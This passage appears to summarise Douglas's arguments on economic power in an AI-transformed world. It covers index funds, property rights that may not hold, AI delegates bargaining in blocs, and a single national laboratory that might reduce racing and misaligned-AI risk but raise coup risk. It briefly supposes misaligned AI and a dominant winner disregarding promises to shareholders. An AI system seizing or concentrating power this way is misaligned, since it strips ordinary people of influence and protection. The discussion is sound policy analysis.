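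The answer only works for people who have savings to invest, and most people's main resource is their labour, which may lose its value. A fund also has to own shares in the winner, which it cannot do if the winning laboratory belongs to a few founders or to a state. And shareholders get paid because courts make companies pay them. Douglas expects that property rights won't hold by default in a world run largely by AI, and he notes that many models assume they will. If he is right, small shareholders would get paid only if the winner chose to keep its promise to them.

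As a remedy, Douglas also suggests that aligned AI delegates might make bargaining so easy that their owners could reach nearly every deal that would benefit all sides. Eight billion delegates could then form blocs big enough to match any company, which eight billion people could not do by talking to one another. He thinks this would greatly weaken many of the dangers, but not all of them, because people can also lose influence to technologies that make them act against their own interests even when no rival gains from it.

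The delegates' agreements would still have to be enforced, and an institution strong enough to enforce them could itself become the large bloc that small holders fear. Douglas sees a similar trade-off in putting AI development under a single national laboratory. He guesses this would probably reduce racing, and with it the risk of misaligned AI, but might make a coup more likely and leave citizens with less power over the state.
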